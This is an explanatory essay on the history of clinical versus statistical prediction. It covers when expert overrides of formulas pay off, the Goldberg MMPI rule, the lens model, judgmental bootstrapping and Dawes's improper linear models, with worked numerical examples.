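If the psychiatrist overrides 20 predictions and is right about 40% of them, the change is 20 × (0.8 − 1) = −4, and the total falls from 75 to 71. If the psychiatrist overrides only five and is right about 80% of them, the change is 5 × (1.6 − 1) = 3, and the total rises to 78. The break-even point is p = 0.5 regardless of how good the formula is, but a better formula makes it harder to reach because it leaves fewer mistakes to find.

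The psychiatrist whose overrides are right 40% of the time has real skill. The formula is wrong for 25 of the 100 patients, so someone who picked 20 patients at random would find about five of its mistakes, while the psychiatrist finds eight. But the other 12 overrides replace a correct prediction with a wrong one. This is why a clinician can sincerely remember many cases in which an override corrected the formula and still be making the predictions worse overall.

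Five overrides are too few to show that a psychiatrist has reached 80% accuracy. A psychiatrist with an even chance of being right on each override would get at least four out of five right about 19% of the time, but at least 16 out of 20 right only about 0.6% of the time. A careful psychiatrist who overrides only a few predictions a year will need several years to make 20 overrides. A hospital can get an answer sooner by pooling the records of all its psychiatrists, but the pooled record shows only how well they do as a group.

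### When one mistake costs more than the other

The break-even point of 0.5 assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, which is often not true. Suppose the psychiatrist only overrides the formula in one direction, by keeping patients in hospital when it predicts they will do well at home. An unnecessary stay does 1 unit of harm, and a relapse at home does 4. For simplicity, assume that staying in hospital prevents the relapse.

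A correct override now saves 4 and an incorrect one costs 1. Overriding is worthwhile on average if 4p is more than 1 − p, which means that p must be above 0.2. In general, the break-even point is

p = cost of a wrong override / (cost of a wrong override + cost of the formula's mistake)

By this standard the psychiatrist who is right only 40% of the time should go on overriding the formula. But a fair comparison would also adjust the formula's predictions for how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the formula sorts the 100 patients into 40 with a 10% risk of relapse, 40 with a 30% risk and 20 with a 45% risk. Nobody's risk is above 50%, so if the formula predicts the more likely outcome for each patient, it predicts that all 100 will do well. The expected number of relapses is 4 + 12 + 9 = 25, which gives the 75 correct predictions we started with. If a relapse is four times as bad as an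 unnecessary stay, the hospital should instead keep everyone whose risk is above 20%.

| Policy | Correct predictions | Relapses at home | Unnecessary stays | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, cut-off at 50% | 75 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| Same, with 20 overrides, 40% correct | 71 | 17 | 12 | 80 |
| Same, with 5 overrides, 80% correct | 78 | 21 | 1 | 85 |
| Formula, cut-off at 20% | 57 | 4 | 39 | 55 |

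The policy with the fewest correct predictions has the lowest cost. The 20 loose overrides are also better than the five accurate ones, even though they lower the hit rate. The psychiatrist who made them was partly correcting for a cut-off set without considering costs, and moving the cut-off corrects for this better than the overrides did. A hospital should therefore check that its formula uses the right cut-off before crediting experts for their overrides.

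After the hospital has moved the cut-off, how often an override needs to be right depends on its direction. A psychiatrist who keeps a low-risk patient in hospital still only needs to be right more than 20% of the time. One who sends home a patient whom the formula would keep risks a relapse to avoid an unnecessary stay, and needs to be right more than 80% of the time.

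## 1958–1986: Experts tested against a rule, trained, and then given the rule

Robert Holt, a psychologist at New York University, thought the studies Meehl reviewed had compared clinicians with formulas unfairly. In a 1958 article, *Clinical and Statistical Prediction: A Reformulation and Some New Data*, he pointed out that people who build a formula first study the outcome they want to predict. They collect past cases, find out which facts go with success and test the formula on new cases. The clinicians had often done none of this. A researcher gave them a file and asked them to predict an outcome they might never have studied systematically.

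Holt called this naive clinical prediction and contrasted it with sophisticated clinical prediction, in which the clinician analyses the task, tries out the interviews and tests in a pilot study, and checks them on fresh cases, as a formula builder would. The clinician, rather than an equation, then combines the facts. Holt's new data came from a long project at the Menninger Foundation, a psychiatric centre in Kansas, on choosing young doctors to train as psychiatrists. He reported that clinicians there predicted better when they worked in the sophisticated way.

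The complaint was reasonable, but Holt's remedy changes several things at once. A clinician who has analysed the task and run a pilot study will collect better facts, and better facts would help an equation too. To show that the clinician should also combine those facts, researchers would have to enter the same interview ratings into an equation and compare its accuracy with the clinician's.

Holt repeated his objection in 1970, in an article whose title asked whether clinical psychology was worthwhile, and again in 1986, in a journal issue that also carried an essay by Meehl. Grove and Meehl named only Holt when they referred readers to the contrary opinion in 1996.

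### Sawyer's eight methods

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer published *Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical*, a review of 45 studies. To address Holt's point, it classified each prediction by how the data were collected and how they were combined. Data could come from a person's interviews or observations, or mechanically from a scored test or form. Sawyer distinguished eight methods this way.

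| Data | A person combines them | A rule combines them |
|---|---|---|
| From a person's interviews or observations | Pure clinical | Trait ratings |
| From tests, forms or records | Profile interpretation | Pure statistical |
| Both kinds | Clinical composite | Mechanical composite |
| Either or both kinds, plus the other side's prediction | Clinical synthesis | Mechanical synthesis |

Several of the earlier studies fit into this table. Sarbin's counsellors, who had test scores and an interview, made a clinical composite, and the clerk they competed with made a pure statistical prediction. The formula that combined the pathologists' nine ratings of each biopsy slide is an example of the trait ratings method. Melton's counsellors attempted a clinical synthesis when they knew the formula's prediction before making their own. In a mechanical synthesis, the clinician's prediction goes into the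 equation as another variable.

Sawyer found that combining data by rule did better than combining it in the head, however the data were collected. He found no study in which the clinicians' overall judgment was clearly superior, even among those in which the clinicians had more information. One of these was Bloom and Brundage's wartime study of sailors entering Navy training schools. Past grades and test scores predicted the sailors' performance better than interviewers did, even though the interviewers also had the test scores.

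Clinicians did better at collecting facts. Predictions tended to be best when a rule combined both kinds of data, including clinicians' observations. Sawyer concluded that clinicians could contribute most by putting their judgments into a form a rule could use. This would keep most of the preparation Holt wanted and remove only the last step.

In the studies Sawyer reviewed, the formula alone predicted better than clinical synthesis, even though a clinician using synthesis has the formula's answer and can change it when it looks wrong. In *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, a conference paper on selecting medical students, Rorer calls this result counterintuitive for most of us. Even when studies show that other people can't improve on the formula, he writes, we still feel that we could by taking account of special circumstances.

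Few of the 45 studies tried more than two or three of the eight methods, so Sawyer's ranking partly compares results from different problems. Lewis Goldberg, a psychologist at the University of Oregon and the Oregon Research Institute, ran a stronger test by using a single diagnostic task and changing what the clinicians knew.

### The Goldberg Rule

The task was to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones by their scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Psychosis involves losing touch with reality, for example through delusions. Psychiatrists at the time used "neurosis" to mean lasting anxiety, obsessions and similar troubles without losing touch with reality.

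Meehl had picked this task because it seemed to suit clinicians. According to the lore about the test, the two kinds of profile differed in their patterns, so the meaning of a high score on one scale depended on the other scales. In 1959 he wrote that a method that added the scales together should in theory be "a very poor substitute" for reading the pattern.

Goldberg (1965), in *Diagnosticians vs. diagnostic signs*, compared clinicians with a large number of formulas for this task. The best formula was a simple sum of five of the test's eleven scales:

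L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

The rule classifies a patient as psychotic if the total is 45 or more and as neurotic if it is lower. MMPI scores are set so that the general population averages 50 on each scale. Here is the calculation for an invented patient.

| Scale | What a high score suggests | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| L (add) | Claims to be unusually virtuous | 50 | 50 |
| Pa (add) | Suspicion of other people | 70 | 120 |
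| Sc (add) | Strange thoughts and experiences | 80 | 200 |
| Hy (subtract) | Physical complaints under stress | 65 | 135 |
| Pt (subtract) | Worry, doubt and compulsions | 75 | 60 |

The total is 60, so the rule classifies the patient as psychotic. If this patient had scored ten points higher on both Hy and Pt, the total would be 40 and the classification would be neurotic, despite the very high score for strange thoughts.

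*Nonlinear Models in Decision Making* (Ganzach, 1998) lists the average scores of the patients on whom Goldberg tested the rule. These averages give a total of 42.4, just on the neurotic side, if the printed average of 5.06 for L is a misprint for 50.6. This fits a group in which 53% of the patients were neurotic. An average member of the public, with 50 on all five scales, gets a total of 50, which the rule classifies as psychotic. The rule works only for people already known to be either neurotic or psychotic. A clerk applying the formula would misclassify every such average person, while a clinician would be unlikely to make that mistake.

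### 861 patients and 29 clinicians

Goldberg found the rule in one set of patients and tested it on another. For the test, he used profiles Meehl had collected from 861 patients at seven hospitals and clinics. Meehl had also recruited 29 clinical psychologists of varying training and experience to rate every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. They had to assign a fixed proportion of the profiles to each step.

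Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970) gives the validity coefficients for each of the seven samples. The third column shows whether the staff who made the official diagnosis had the patient's MMPI results.

| Sample | Patients | Staff had MMPI results | Typical clinician | Best clinician | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | Unknown | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| B | 77 | No | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
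| C | 103 | Yes | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| D | 42 | No | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| E | 181 | No | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| F | 166 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| G | 200 | Yes | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| All | 861 | | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The rule beat the typical clinician in every sample except A, where it lost narrowly. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl converted the overall results into hit rates of 62% for the typical clinician, 67% for the best one and 70% for the rule. The rule therefore classified about 69 more of the 861 patients correctly than the typical clinician did. Predicting neurosis for every patient would have been right 53% of the time.

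The best clinician in each of samples A, C and E beat the rule, but this was not the same person in all three. Meehl had warned that the best performer in a small group may only be the luckiest, and with 29 clinicians and as few as 42 patients in a sample, someone was bound to score well by chance. No clinician matched the rule across all 861 patients. Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians, which cancels out some individual errors, raised the coefficient only to 0.35.

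The staff's diagnoses are a weak point of the study. They rested mainly on the patient's past and present behaviour, but in samples C, F and G the staff also had the MMPI results, which would have given an unfair advantage to a clinician who read the test as the staff did. The three samples in which the staff did not have the results are a fairer test. In those, the rule averages 0.34 and the typical clinician 0.18, weighted by the number of patients. In C, F and G, the averages are 0.48 and 0.31. The staff's access to the results may have raised everybody's score, but the gap between the rule and the typical clinician is almost the same.

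A diagnosis is a judgment, unlike a parole violation or a grade. If one of the 29 clinicians noticed a psychosis that the hospital had missed, the study counted that as an error. The rule may have had the easier task of predicting which patients hospital staff tended to call psychotic.

### The patterns clinicians saw

Clinicians' lore about patterns was nearly useless on these data. In a later study, Goldberg tested whether each of 65 patterns that clinicians commonly used improved on the predictions from a sum of the scales. Only one did so at the usual level of statistical significance, when about three would be expected by chance.

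The clinicians' judgments did contain some information that a sum of the scales did not. Goldberg removed from both the judgments and the diagnoses everything that an equation with all eleven scales could explain, then correlated what remained. The typical clinician's correlation was very small, at 0.08, but it was positive in six of the seven samples.

Nearly thirty years later, Ganzach found out where it came from. He divided the scales into a neurotic group and a psychotic group and measured how unevenly a patient scored within each. He took each score's distance from the patient's average for that group, squared the distances, added them and took the square root. Suppose one patient scores 70 on two psychotic scales and another scores 90 and 50. Both average 70, but the first patient's unevenness is 0 and the second's is about 28. Ganzach found that uneven scores on the psychotic scales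 pointed to psychosis. This is probably because the hospitals diagnosed psychosis if a patient had even one strong psychotic symptom, so one very high score meant more than two moderate ones.

The 29 clinicians had been using this pattern, and those who gave more weight to uneven psychotic scores did better on the part of the task that a sum can't capture (the correlation was 0.57). Ganzach then built an equation on one set of patients and tested it on the other. Adding the two measures of unevenness raised the equation's correlation with the diagnosis from 0.44 to 0.46, and from 0.41 to 0.45 when he swapped the sets. This was the approach Sawyer had recommended, and the clinicians' insight was more useful in a formula than in their own judgments.

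### Four thousand practice judgments

Holt could still have objected that the 29 clinicians had not studied the outcome, so Goldberg and Leonard Rorer, his colleague at the Oregon Research Institute, trained people on the task. According to the 1989 article in *Science*, each trainee got packets containing 300 new MMPI profiles, with the correct diagnosis on the back of each so that they could check every judgment immediately. After 4,000 practice judgments, none of them matched the rule's 70% on the test cases.

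Few clinicians get feedback this quickly or this often. But the practice may have taught trainees less than the total of 4,000 judgments suggests, because there were only 300 profiles. A trainee saw each one about 13 times and might have started to remember individual patients instead of learning what psychotic profiles have in common.

The feedback was also hard to learn from. A trainee who discovered the Goldberg Rule on the first morning would still see from the answers on the backs of the profiles that she was wrong about three times in ten. If she changed her method in response to these errors, she would replace the best available rule with a worse one. To do well, she would have to accept the errors and keep using the rule, which is difficult for someone trying hard to improve.

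### Clinicians who were given the answer

Goldberg and Rorer then tried the clinical synthesis by giving some of the trainees, including all of the experts, the rule's result for each profile. These trainees knew how accurate the rule was overall and could use or ignore its results. Most improved modestly, but every one of them would have done better by always following the rule.

The clinicians therefore did better with the rule's answer than without it, but worse than the rule alone, because their changes made its answers less accurate overall. A clinic whose psychologists work without the rule would gain by showing them its result, but a clinic that already uses the rule would lose accuracy by letting them adjust it, at least on this task.

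Leli and Filskov found the same in 1984 with a different task, recognising progressive brain damage from intelligence test results. They derived a rule from one set of cases and tested it on new ones, where it was right 83% of the time. Clinicians judged the new cases from the same data, with or without the rule's result.

| | Without the rule's result | With the rule's result |
|---|---|---|
| Less experienced clinicians | 63% | 68% |
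| Experienced clinicians | 58% | 75% |
| Rule alone | 83% | |

With the rule's result in front of them, the experienced clinicians got 75 cases in 100 right, eight fewer than the rule, so they must have overridden it at least eight times per 100 cases. That minimum assumes every override was wrong. The rule is wrong in 17% of cases, so if they had chosen which cases to override at random, 17% of their overrides would have been right, and it would have taken about 12 overrides to lose eight cases. The less experienced clinicians must have overridden the rule at least 15 times per 100 cases, or about 23 times if they chose at random. If the clinicians had some skill at spotting the rule's errors, they must have overridden it even more often.

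The experienced clinicians scored lower than their juniors without the rule but higher with it, gaining 17 points to the juniors' five. Perhaps experience had taught them when to defer to the rule.

### Baseball experts

A 1986 baseball study by Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen suggests the opposite about experience. The researchers asked people to pick the winner of the National League's Most Valuable Player award from a few candidates, none of them pitchers, for seasons between 1940 and 1961. They gave participants a simple rule, to choose the player whose team had finished highest in the standings, and told them, correctly, that it was right 70% of the time. They chose this accuracy to match the Goldberg Rule's.

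Before this, a test of baseball's rules and terminology had divided the participants into experts and non-experts. Always following the rule would have given 14 correct answers, which implies about 20 questions. Both groups averaged fewer than 14, and the experts did worse than the non-experts. The non-experts reported following the rule more often, and Dawes and colleagues attribute the difference to this. The experts did worse even though some of them could probably remember who had won, which the rule didn't take into account.

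Knowing what a balk is doesn't make anyone good at predicting how sportswriters vote, so the study tested the confidence that comes with knowing a subject more than it tested skill at prediction. The explanation also depends on people's own reports of how they made their choices. Still, knowledge could plausibly hurt, because an expert can think of a reason why this player, in this season, was special, while a non-expert has little to go on except the standings.

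Another experiment in the same paper is relevant to Goldberg and Rorer's training. Students guessed from course grades which other students had won academic honours, again with a rule that was right about 70% of the time. Students who could earn money for accuracy, and those who were told after each answer whether it was right, followed the rule less and did worse than students offered neither money nor feedback. Like a trainee who turns over a profile and finds that the rule was wrong, they seem to have looked for something better.

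### How little evidence there was

By 1993, Dawes and colleagues could cite only three works for their claim that experts who adjust a formula's prediction do worse than the formula alone: Goldberg's, the baseball paper, which Dawes had helped to write, and Sawyer's review. They conceded that the number of contexts was small. Leli and Filskov's study adds one more. Researchers returned to this design on a larger scale only much later, most recently with doctors who receive advice from AI systems.

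The experts in Goldberg's and in Leli and Filskov's experiments also had no information that the rule lacked, apart from scales or scores it had ignored. They never met the patients, so a broken-leg case, in which the expert knows a decisive fact that the formula omits, could hardly arise. The experiments tested whether experts could improve on a formula by thinking harder about the same facts, and on these tasks they could not. The experiments provide little evidence about experts who know something the formula doesn't, though the results of Melton's counsellors, who had interviewed their students for up to an hour, give little reason for optimism.

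A study of parole decisions in Pennsylvania looked at experts who knew more, although they did not see a formula's prediction. John Carroll and his colleagues followed prisoners whom the parole board considered in 1977 and 1978. Before each decision, an interviewer who had the prisoner's record and earlier reports rated his prospects and the risk that he would commit new crimes. According to Dawes and colleagues, none of these ratings correlated above 0.06 with whether the prisoner failed within a year. An equation using three facts from the record (the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules) had a correlation of 0.22.

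The comparison is a little unfair to the interviewers. The board followed their recommendation in all but one of 743 cases, so most of the prisoners they considered dangerous stayed in prison, and nobody could check whether those ratings were right. Even good ratings would have had a weaker correlation with the outcome when only the more promising prisoners were compared. But the board released 85% of the prisoners, enough that a useful rating could still have shown a correlation. Among those who committed new crimes, the interviewers' ratings of violence had a correlation of 0.27 with the seriousness of the crime, compared with 0.45 for a single yes-or-no fact, whether the prisoner had used heroin.

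No one tested whether experts would override a rule more wisely if they knew where it was weak. Goldberg's trainees knew how accurate their rule was overall, but its validity coefficient varied between hospitals, from 0.56 in sample G to 0.27 in sample E. A clinician at hospital E would have had good reason to trust the rule less than its overall accuracy suggested. Even there, the rule did better than the typical clinician, whose coefficient was only 0.20.

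## 1955–1979: Why a formula can beat the expert it copies

Goldberg found his rule by comparing patients' test scores with diagnoses that hospitals had already made. Many experts lack such records. For example, a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre rates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide, but only occasionally learns what happened to one of them. In 1970 Goldberg asked whether anyone could improve such a psychologist's predictions without collecting outcomes. He proposed fitting a formula to the psychologist's own ratings and using it to rate future callers. The formula is a model of the expert, and the older literature calls the method "bootstrapping".

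In most of the studies that tried this, the formula predicted better than the psychologist it copied, even though everything in it came from the psychologist, mistakes included. An equation that psychologists had worked out a few years earlier explains how this can happen.

### The lens model

The perception psychologist Egon Brunswik pointed out that people judge most things indirectly, from cues that are only partly reliable. Someone guessing the distance to a hill, for example, relies on cues such as its apparent size and haziness. Brunswik drew the thing to be judged on one side, the person's judgment on the other and the cues in between, like a lens that light passes through. In 1955 Kenneth Hammond applied the idea to clinicians, with test scores and other facts in a file as the cues and the patient's condition as the thing to be judged.

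A researcher can describe each side of the lens with a linear formula, meaning one that multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results. Fitting the weights to the outcomes gives the best linear formula for those cases. Fitting them to the expert's judgments gives the model of the expert. In 1964 Hammond and two colleagues used these formulas to split an expert's validity coefficient into parts, and a simplified version by Ledyard Tucker is the one Goldberg used:

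accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

| Term | What it stands for | Correlation between |
|---|---|---|
| Re | How predictable the outcome is from the cues | The best linear formula's predictions and the outcomes |
| Rs | How consistently the expert follows one set of weights | The model of the expert and the expert's actual judgments |
| G | How well the expert's weights match the best ones | The predictions of the two formulas |
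| C | Valid intuition beyond the linear part | What the two formulas leave unexplained on each side |

The equation follows from splitting each outcome into the best formula's prediction plus a remainder, and each judgment into the model's prediction plus a remainder. Regression leaves remainders that are uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the cues. The expert's judgments can therefore correlate with the outcomes only if the two sets of predictions correlate or the two sets of remainders do. If outcomes and judgments are both scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the predictions have standard deviations of Re and Rs, which gives the first term of the equation. The remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − Re²) and √(1 − Rs²), which gives the second term.

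An expert's Rs can be below 1 because she judges the same file differently when she is tired, or because she uses a pattern that no weighted sum can reproduce. Random variation adds nothing to C on average, but such a pattern raises C if it predicts the outcome.

A model of the expert applies its weights the same way every time, so its Rs is 1, the second half of the equation is zero, and its accuracy is G·Re. Suppose an admissions officer's weights match the best ones fairly well (G = 0.9), the cues predict grades moderately (Re = 0.6), and the officer is somewhat inconsistent (Rs = 0.7). If the officer has no valid intuition beyond the weights, C is 0 and the officer's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.38. The model's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

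If C is 0.3 instead, the second term of the equation adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.17, and the officer predicts more accurately than the model.

| | C = 0 | C = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions officer | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Model of the officer | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Best linear formula | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Replacing the officer with the model removes the inconsistency, which adds G·Re·(1 − Rs), or 0.16 here, to accuracy. It also loses whatever the officer's intuition contributed. With these numbers, the officer is more accurate than the model only if C is above 0.28.

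None of this helps if the weights are bad. In *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, Armstrong (2001) mentions experiments in which academic reviewers were biased against surprising and important findings. Applying that bias more consistently would make the reviews worse, and he suggests that researchers with new findings would be better off with unreliable reviewers.

### The clinicians and their models

Goldberg tested the method on data he already had, the judgments of 29 clinicians on the MMPI profiles of 861 patients. He fitted a formula to each clinician's ratings, with one weight for each of eleven scales. He then compared the formula's predictions and the clinician's ratings with the hospitals' diagnoses.

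The models beat 25 of the 29 clinicians, but not by much. The typical clinician had a validity coefficient of 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. Replacing a clinician with the model raised validity by at most 0.07 and lowered it by at most about 0.01.

The lens equation accounts for the small gain. For the typical clinician, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08. The linear term comes to 0.24 and the intuitive term to 0.05. (They add up to 0.29 instead of 0.28 because they are rounded averages over 29 people.) With a C of about 0.13, the typical clinician would have matched the model. In the hospital E sample, the clinicians clearly outperformed their models, 0.20 to 0.13. Their weights were a poor match for the best ones there, with a G of only 0.24, and C reached 0.19.

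A formula with eleven weights can overfit a clinician's judgments just as it can overfit outcomes, so Goldberg also built the models on some patients and tested them on the rest. Models built on 123 patients beat 23 of the 29 clinicians on the other 738, and models built on 86 patients beat 21 of them.

A model of the 29 clinicians' average rating scored 0.33, better than the typical model of a single clinician but slightly worse than the average itself, which scored 0.35. Averaging had already cancelled most of the random variation, so the model had little left to remove, and it lost some of the clinicians' valid intuition. But averaging requires every clinician to rate every patient. Goldberg suggested averaging where the clinicians' time is cheap or a small gain in accuracy matters a great deal, and using a model of the average where time is short.

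Wiggins and Kohen got a stronger result in 1971. Eighty graduate students in psychology at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures, including aptitude tests, college grades and ratings by fellow students. The models beat all 80, with an average coefficient of 0.50 against the students' 0.33. In a repeat at the University of Oregon, the models beat 40 of 41 students.

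### Weights drawn at random

Robyn Dawes, who worked with Goldberg and Rorer in Oregon, at first gave the same explanation as Goldberg. An expert applies sound principles inconsistently, because of headaches, boredom or a run of strong applications that makes the next one look weak. The model applies the same principles without these errors.

This argument doesn't show that the expert's weights are worth copying, because any formula applies its weights with perfect consistency. Testing the expert's weights requires comparing them with weights from another source. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reports that the question had seemed too absurd to bother with until he had a research assistant with nothing better to do.

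The assistant put all the cues on a common scale and reversed them where necessary so that higher values pointed towards a higher outcome. For each cue he drew a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, ignored any minus sign and used the result as the weight. He built 10,000 such formulas for each data set. Dawes also tried equal weights, which means adding up the cues. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the results in 1974, and *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) brought them together. Each figure is a validity coefficient averaged over the experts, their models or the random formulas.

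| What was predicted, and by whom | Expert | Model of expert | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Best linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 29 clinicians | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, 80 Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, 41 Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
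| Later faculty ratings, Oregon admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of an ellipse, laboratory volunteers | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

The last column overstates each formula's accuracy, because it scores the formula on the cases used to fit it. The admissions committee's coefficient of 0.19 is uncertain, since it rests on only 23 of the 111 students. The committee had also admitted all of them, so its ratings covered a narrower range.

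Random weights did better than the experts' own weights in three rows of the table and worse in two. Dawes withdrew his earlier explanation with the words "I was wrong", but admitted he wasn't quite ready to give up the idea that a model distils the essence of an expert.

By the lens equation, a linear formula's accuracy on these cases is its G times Re, so we can find its G by dividing its coefficient by the one in the last column. The clinicians' and students' weights were about as good as random weights with the right signs. For the psychiatric patients, G is 0.67 for the clinicians' weights, 0.65 for random weights and 0.74 for equal weights. For the Illinois grades, it is 0.72 for the Illinois students' weights, 0.74 for random weights and 0.87 for equal weights.

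Someone still had to decide which facts to collect and know the sign of each one, such as that a higher aptitude score goes with better grades. Dawes thought this was the real contribution of experts, and it can be enough for a very crude formula. With data from a colleague, he predicted whether couples were happily married by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. Of 42 couples, 30 called themselves happy, and two of those argued more often than they made love, as did all 12 unhappy couples. In a second group of 27, the difference correlated at 0.40 with rated happiness.

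### Why the weights matter so little

Suppose the best formula is X + 2Y, and someone swaps the weights and uses 2X + Y. If X and Y are on the same scale and unrelated, the two formulas still correlate 0.80. If X and Y correlate 0.5, as school grades and test scores might, the formulas correlate 0.93. In the second case, with an Re of 0.6, the mistake lowers accuracy from 0.60 to 0.56.

*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) gives a more general argument. Suppose a predictor and an outcome each have a standard deviation of 1, and the predictor's best weight is 0.9. It then explains 81% of the variance in the outcome. Using a different weight reduces the explained variance by the square of the error in the weight, so small errors have very little effect on prediction. A weight of 0.8, for example, still explains 80%.

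With several unrelated predictors, the losses add up. Wainer supposes that the best weights could lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75 and replaces them all with 0.5. He puts the average loss at 1/96 of the outcome's variance per predictor, but this seems to be a slip, because the average squared distance from the middle of a range 0.5 wide is 0.5²/12, or 1/48. Even with this larger loss, the best formula for three predictors would explain about 81% of the variance and equal weights about 75%, which means correlations of 0.90 and 0.87. The loss is smaller when the predictors correlate positively with one another.

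Averaging imperfect predictions cancels some of their errors. This is why the average prediction of 29 clinicians was better than the typical clinician's. It is also why equal weights do better than random ones, since averaging all the random formulas gives a formula with equal weights.

Equal weights can even beat a regression fitted to real outcomes, as they did for the Illinois grades. Regression has to estimate each weight from the data, and 90 students are too few to estimate ten weights well. Dawes says regression needs 15 or 20 cases per predictor to do better than equal weights on new cases.

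### When the weights do matter

Wainer concluded that anyone who only wants to predict will very rarely need unequal weights. The first row of Dawes's table is a large exception. On new patients, equal weights over the MMPI scales scored 0.34 and regression scored 0.46. The 861 patients were plenty for estimating weights on eleven scales.

Wainer's argument works best if the predictors correlate positively once they all point the same way, but the MMPI scales don't. According to the correlations that Ganzach lists, a high score for strange thoughts (Sc) points weakly to psychosis, and a high score for physical complaints (Hy) points weakly to neurosis. But the two scores rise together, with a correlation of 0.45, probably because very troubled patients score high on everything. Once we reverse Hy so that it also points to psychosis, the correlation becomes −0.45. If X and Y are two predictors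 with that correlation, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate only 0.55.

The choice of scales matters too, because leaving a scale out gives it a weight of zero. The worry scale, Pt, improves the prediction, though a sensible person might drop it because it has almost no correlation with the diagnosis by itself (−0.03). Sc alone has a correlation of 0.19 with the diagnosis. Because Sc and Pt correlate 0.77, subtracting Pt from Sc raises that correlation to about 0.32. This seems to remove the general distress that both kinds of patient share. The Goldberg Rule subtracts Pt, and with equal weights on only five scales it reached 0.44, almost as good as regression.

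A negative correlation can also come from selection. If a college admits applicants with weak grades only when their test scores are high, grades and test scores may be negatively correlated among its students even if they are positively correlated in the population. The choice of weights could then matter a good deal for ranking admitted students, even if it hardly matters for ranking applicants.

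Experts can also give heavy weight to a cue that predicts nothing. Armstrong describes a 1917 study in which Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn, the usual way to forecast crop size at the time. A formula reproduced their ratings closely but correlated only weakly with the actual yield, because the experts put too much weight on the length of the ear. Hughes never reported how accurate the experts were. Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, drew attention to the result in 1923. In a 1984 study, 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated 0.49 with how suspicious a patient seemed, but suspiciousness correlated −0.03 with actual assaults.

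Fitting a formula to the experts' judgments at least makes such a weight explicit, so they can argue about it. Hammond used a similar approach in 1974, when Denver's police wanted a hollow-point bullet that would stop attackers more reliably and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. He and his colleague Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should do, then had ballistics experts rate each bullet on stopping power, risk of serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each should count, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that rated better than the existing one on all three, and the city council accepted it. They didn't test predictions against outcomes, so the case is little evidence of accuracy. It does suggest why weights so often don't matter, because Dawes notes that only eight bullets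 were worth considering under any weighting.

### Do experts see patterns that a sum misses?

The lore about MMPI patterns was part of a wider belief that experts interpret each fact in light of the others. If they do, a weighted sum would imitate the expert poorly and predict poorly. Researchers spent more than ten years looking for evidence to support both claims.

In one of the first attempts to copy an expert with a formula, Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, modeled a psychologist who judged how sociable 150 people were from eight personality scores. The psychologist said he considered some scores only in pairs and ignored others unless they were extreme. A formula that included these rules correlated 0.88 with his judgments, while a plain weighted sum of the scores correlated 0.91.

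This doesn't prove that the psychologist was adding up scores in his head, because a formula can reproduce somebody's judgments without describing how the person reached them. Hoffman called such a formula "paramorphic", a word he borrowed from mineralogy, where two crystals can have the same chemical composition but different structures.

Rorer showed how easily this happens by simulating experts on a computer. He programmed eleven rules for judging applicants from three scores, each from 0 to 3, and then treated the results as though they came from human experts whose methods he did not know. Some were rules that members of an admissions committee said they used, such as judging an applicant by the lowest score.

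One rule multiplied two of the scores instead of adding them, but the best weighted sum still correlated 0.88 with it. That sum is 1.5 times the total of the two scores, minus 2.25.

| Scores | Product | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −2.25 |
| 3 and 0 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 2 and 1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 3 and 3 | 9 | 6.75 |

The sum wrongly gives an applicant with a 3 and a 0 the same score as one with a 2 and a 1. But it puts strong applicants near the top and weak ones near the bottom, which is most of what a correlation measures. Similarly, the experimenters assigned each ellipse in Dawes's table a value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products. The sum of the three features still had a correlation of 0.97 with those values.

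According to Dawes, a sum works well if a higher value on each cue goes with a higher outcome whatever the values of the other cues, even if the size of the effect varies. Errors in measuring the cues also make a sum fit better. When scores are unreliable, a sharp rule such as "both scores must be above 5" turns into a gradual slope, which a sum can match more closely.

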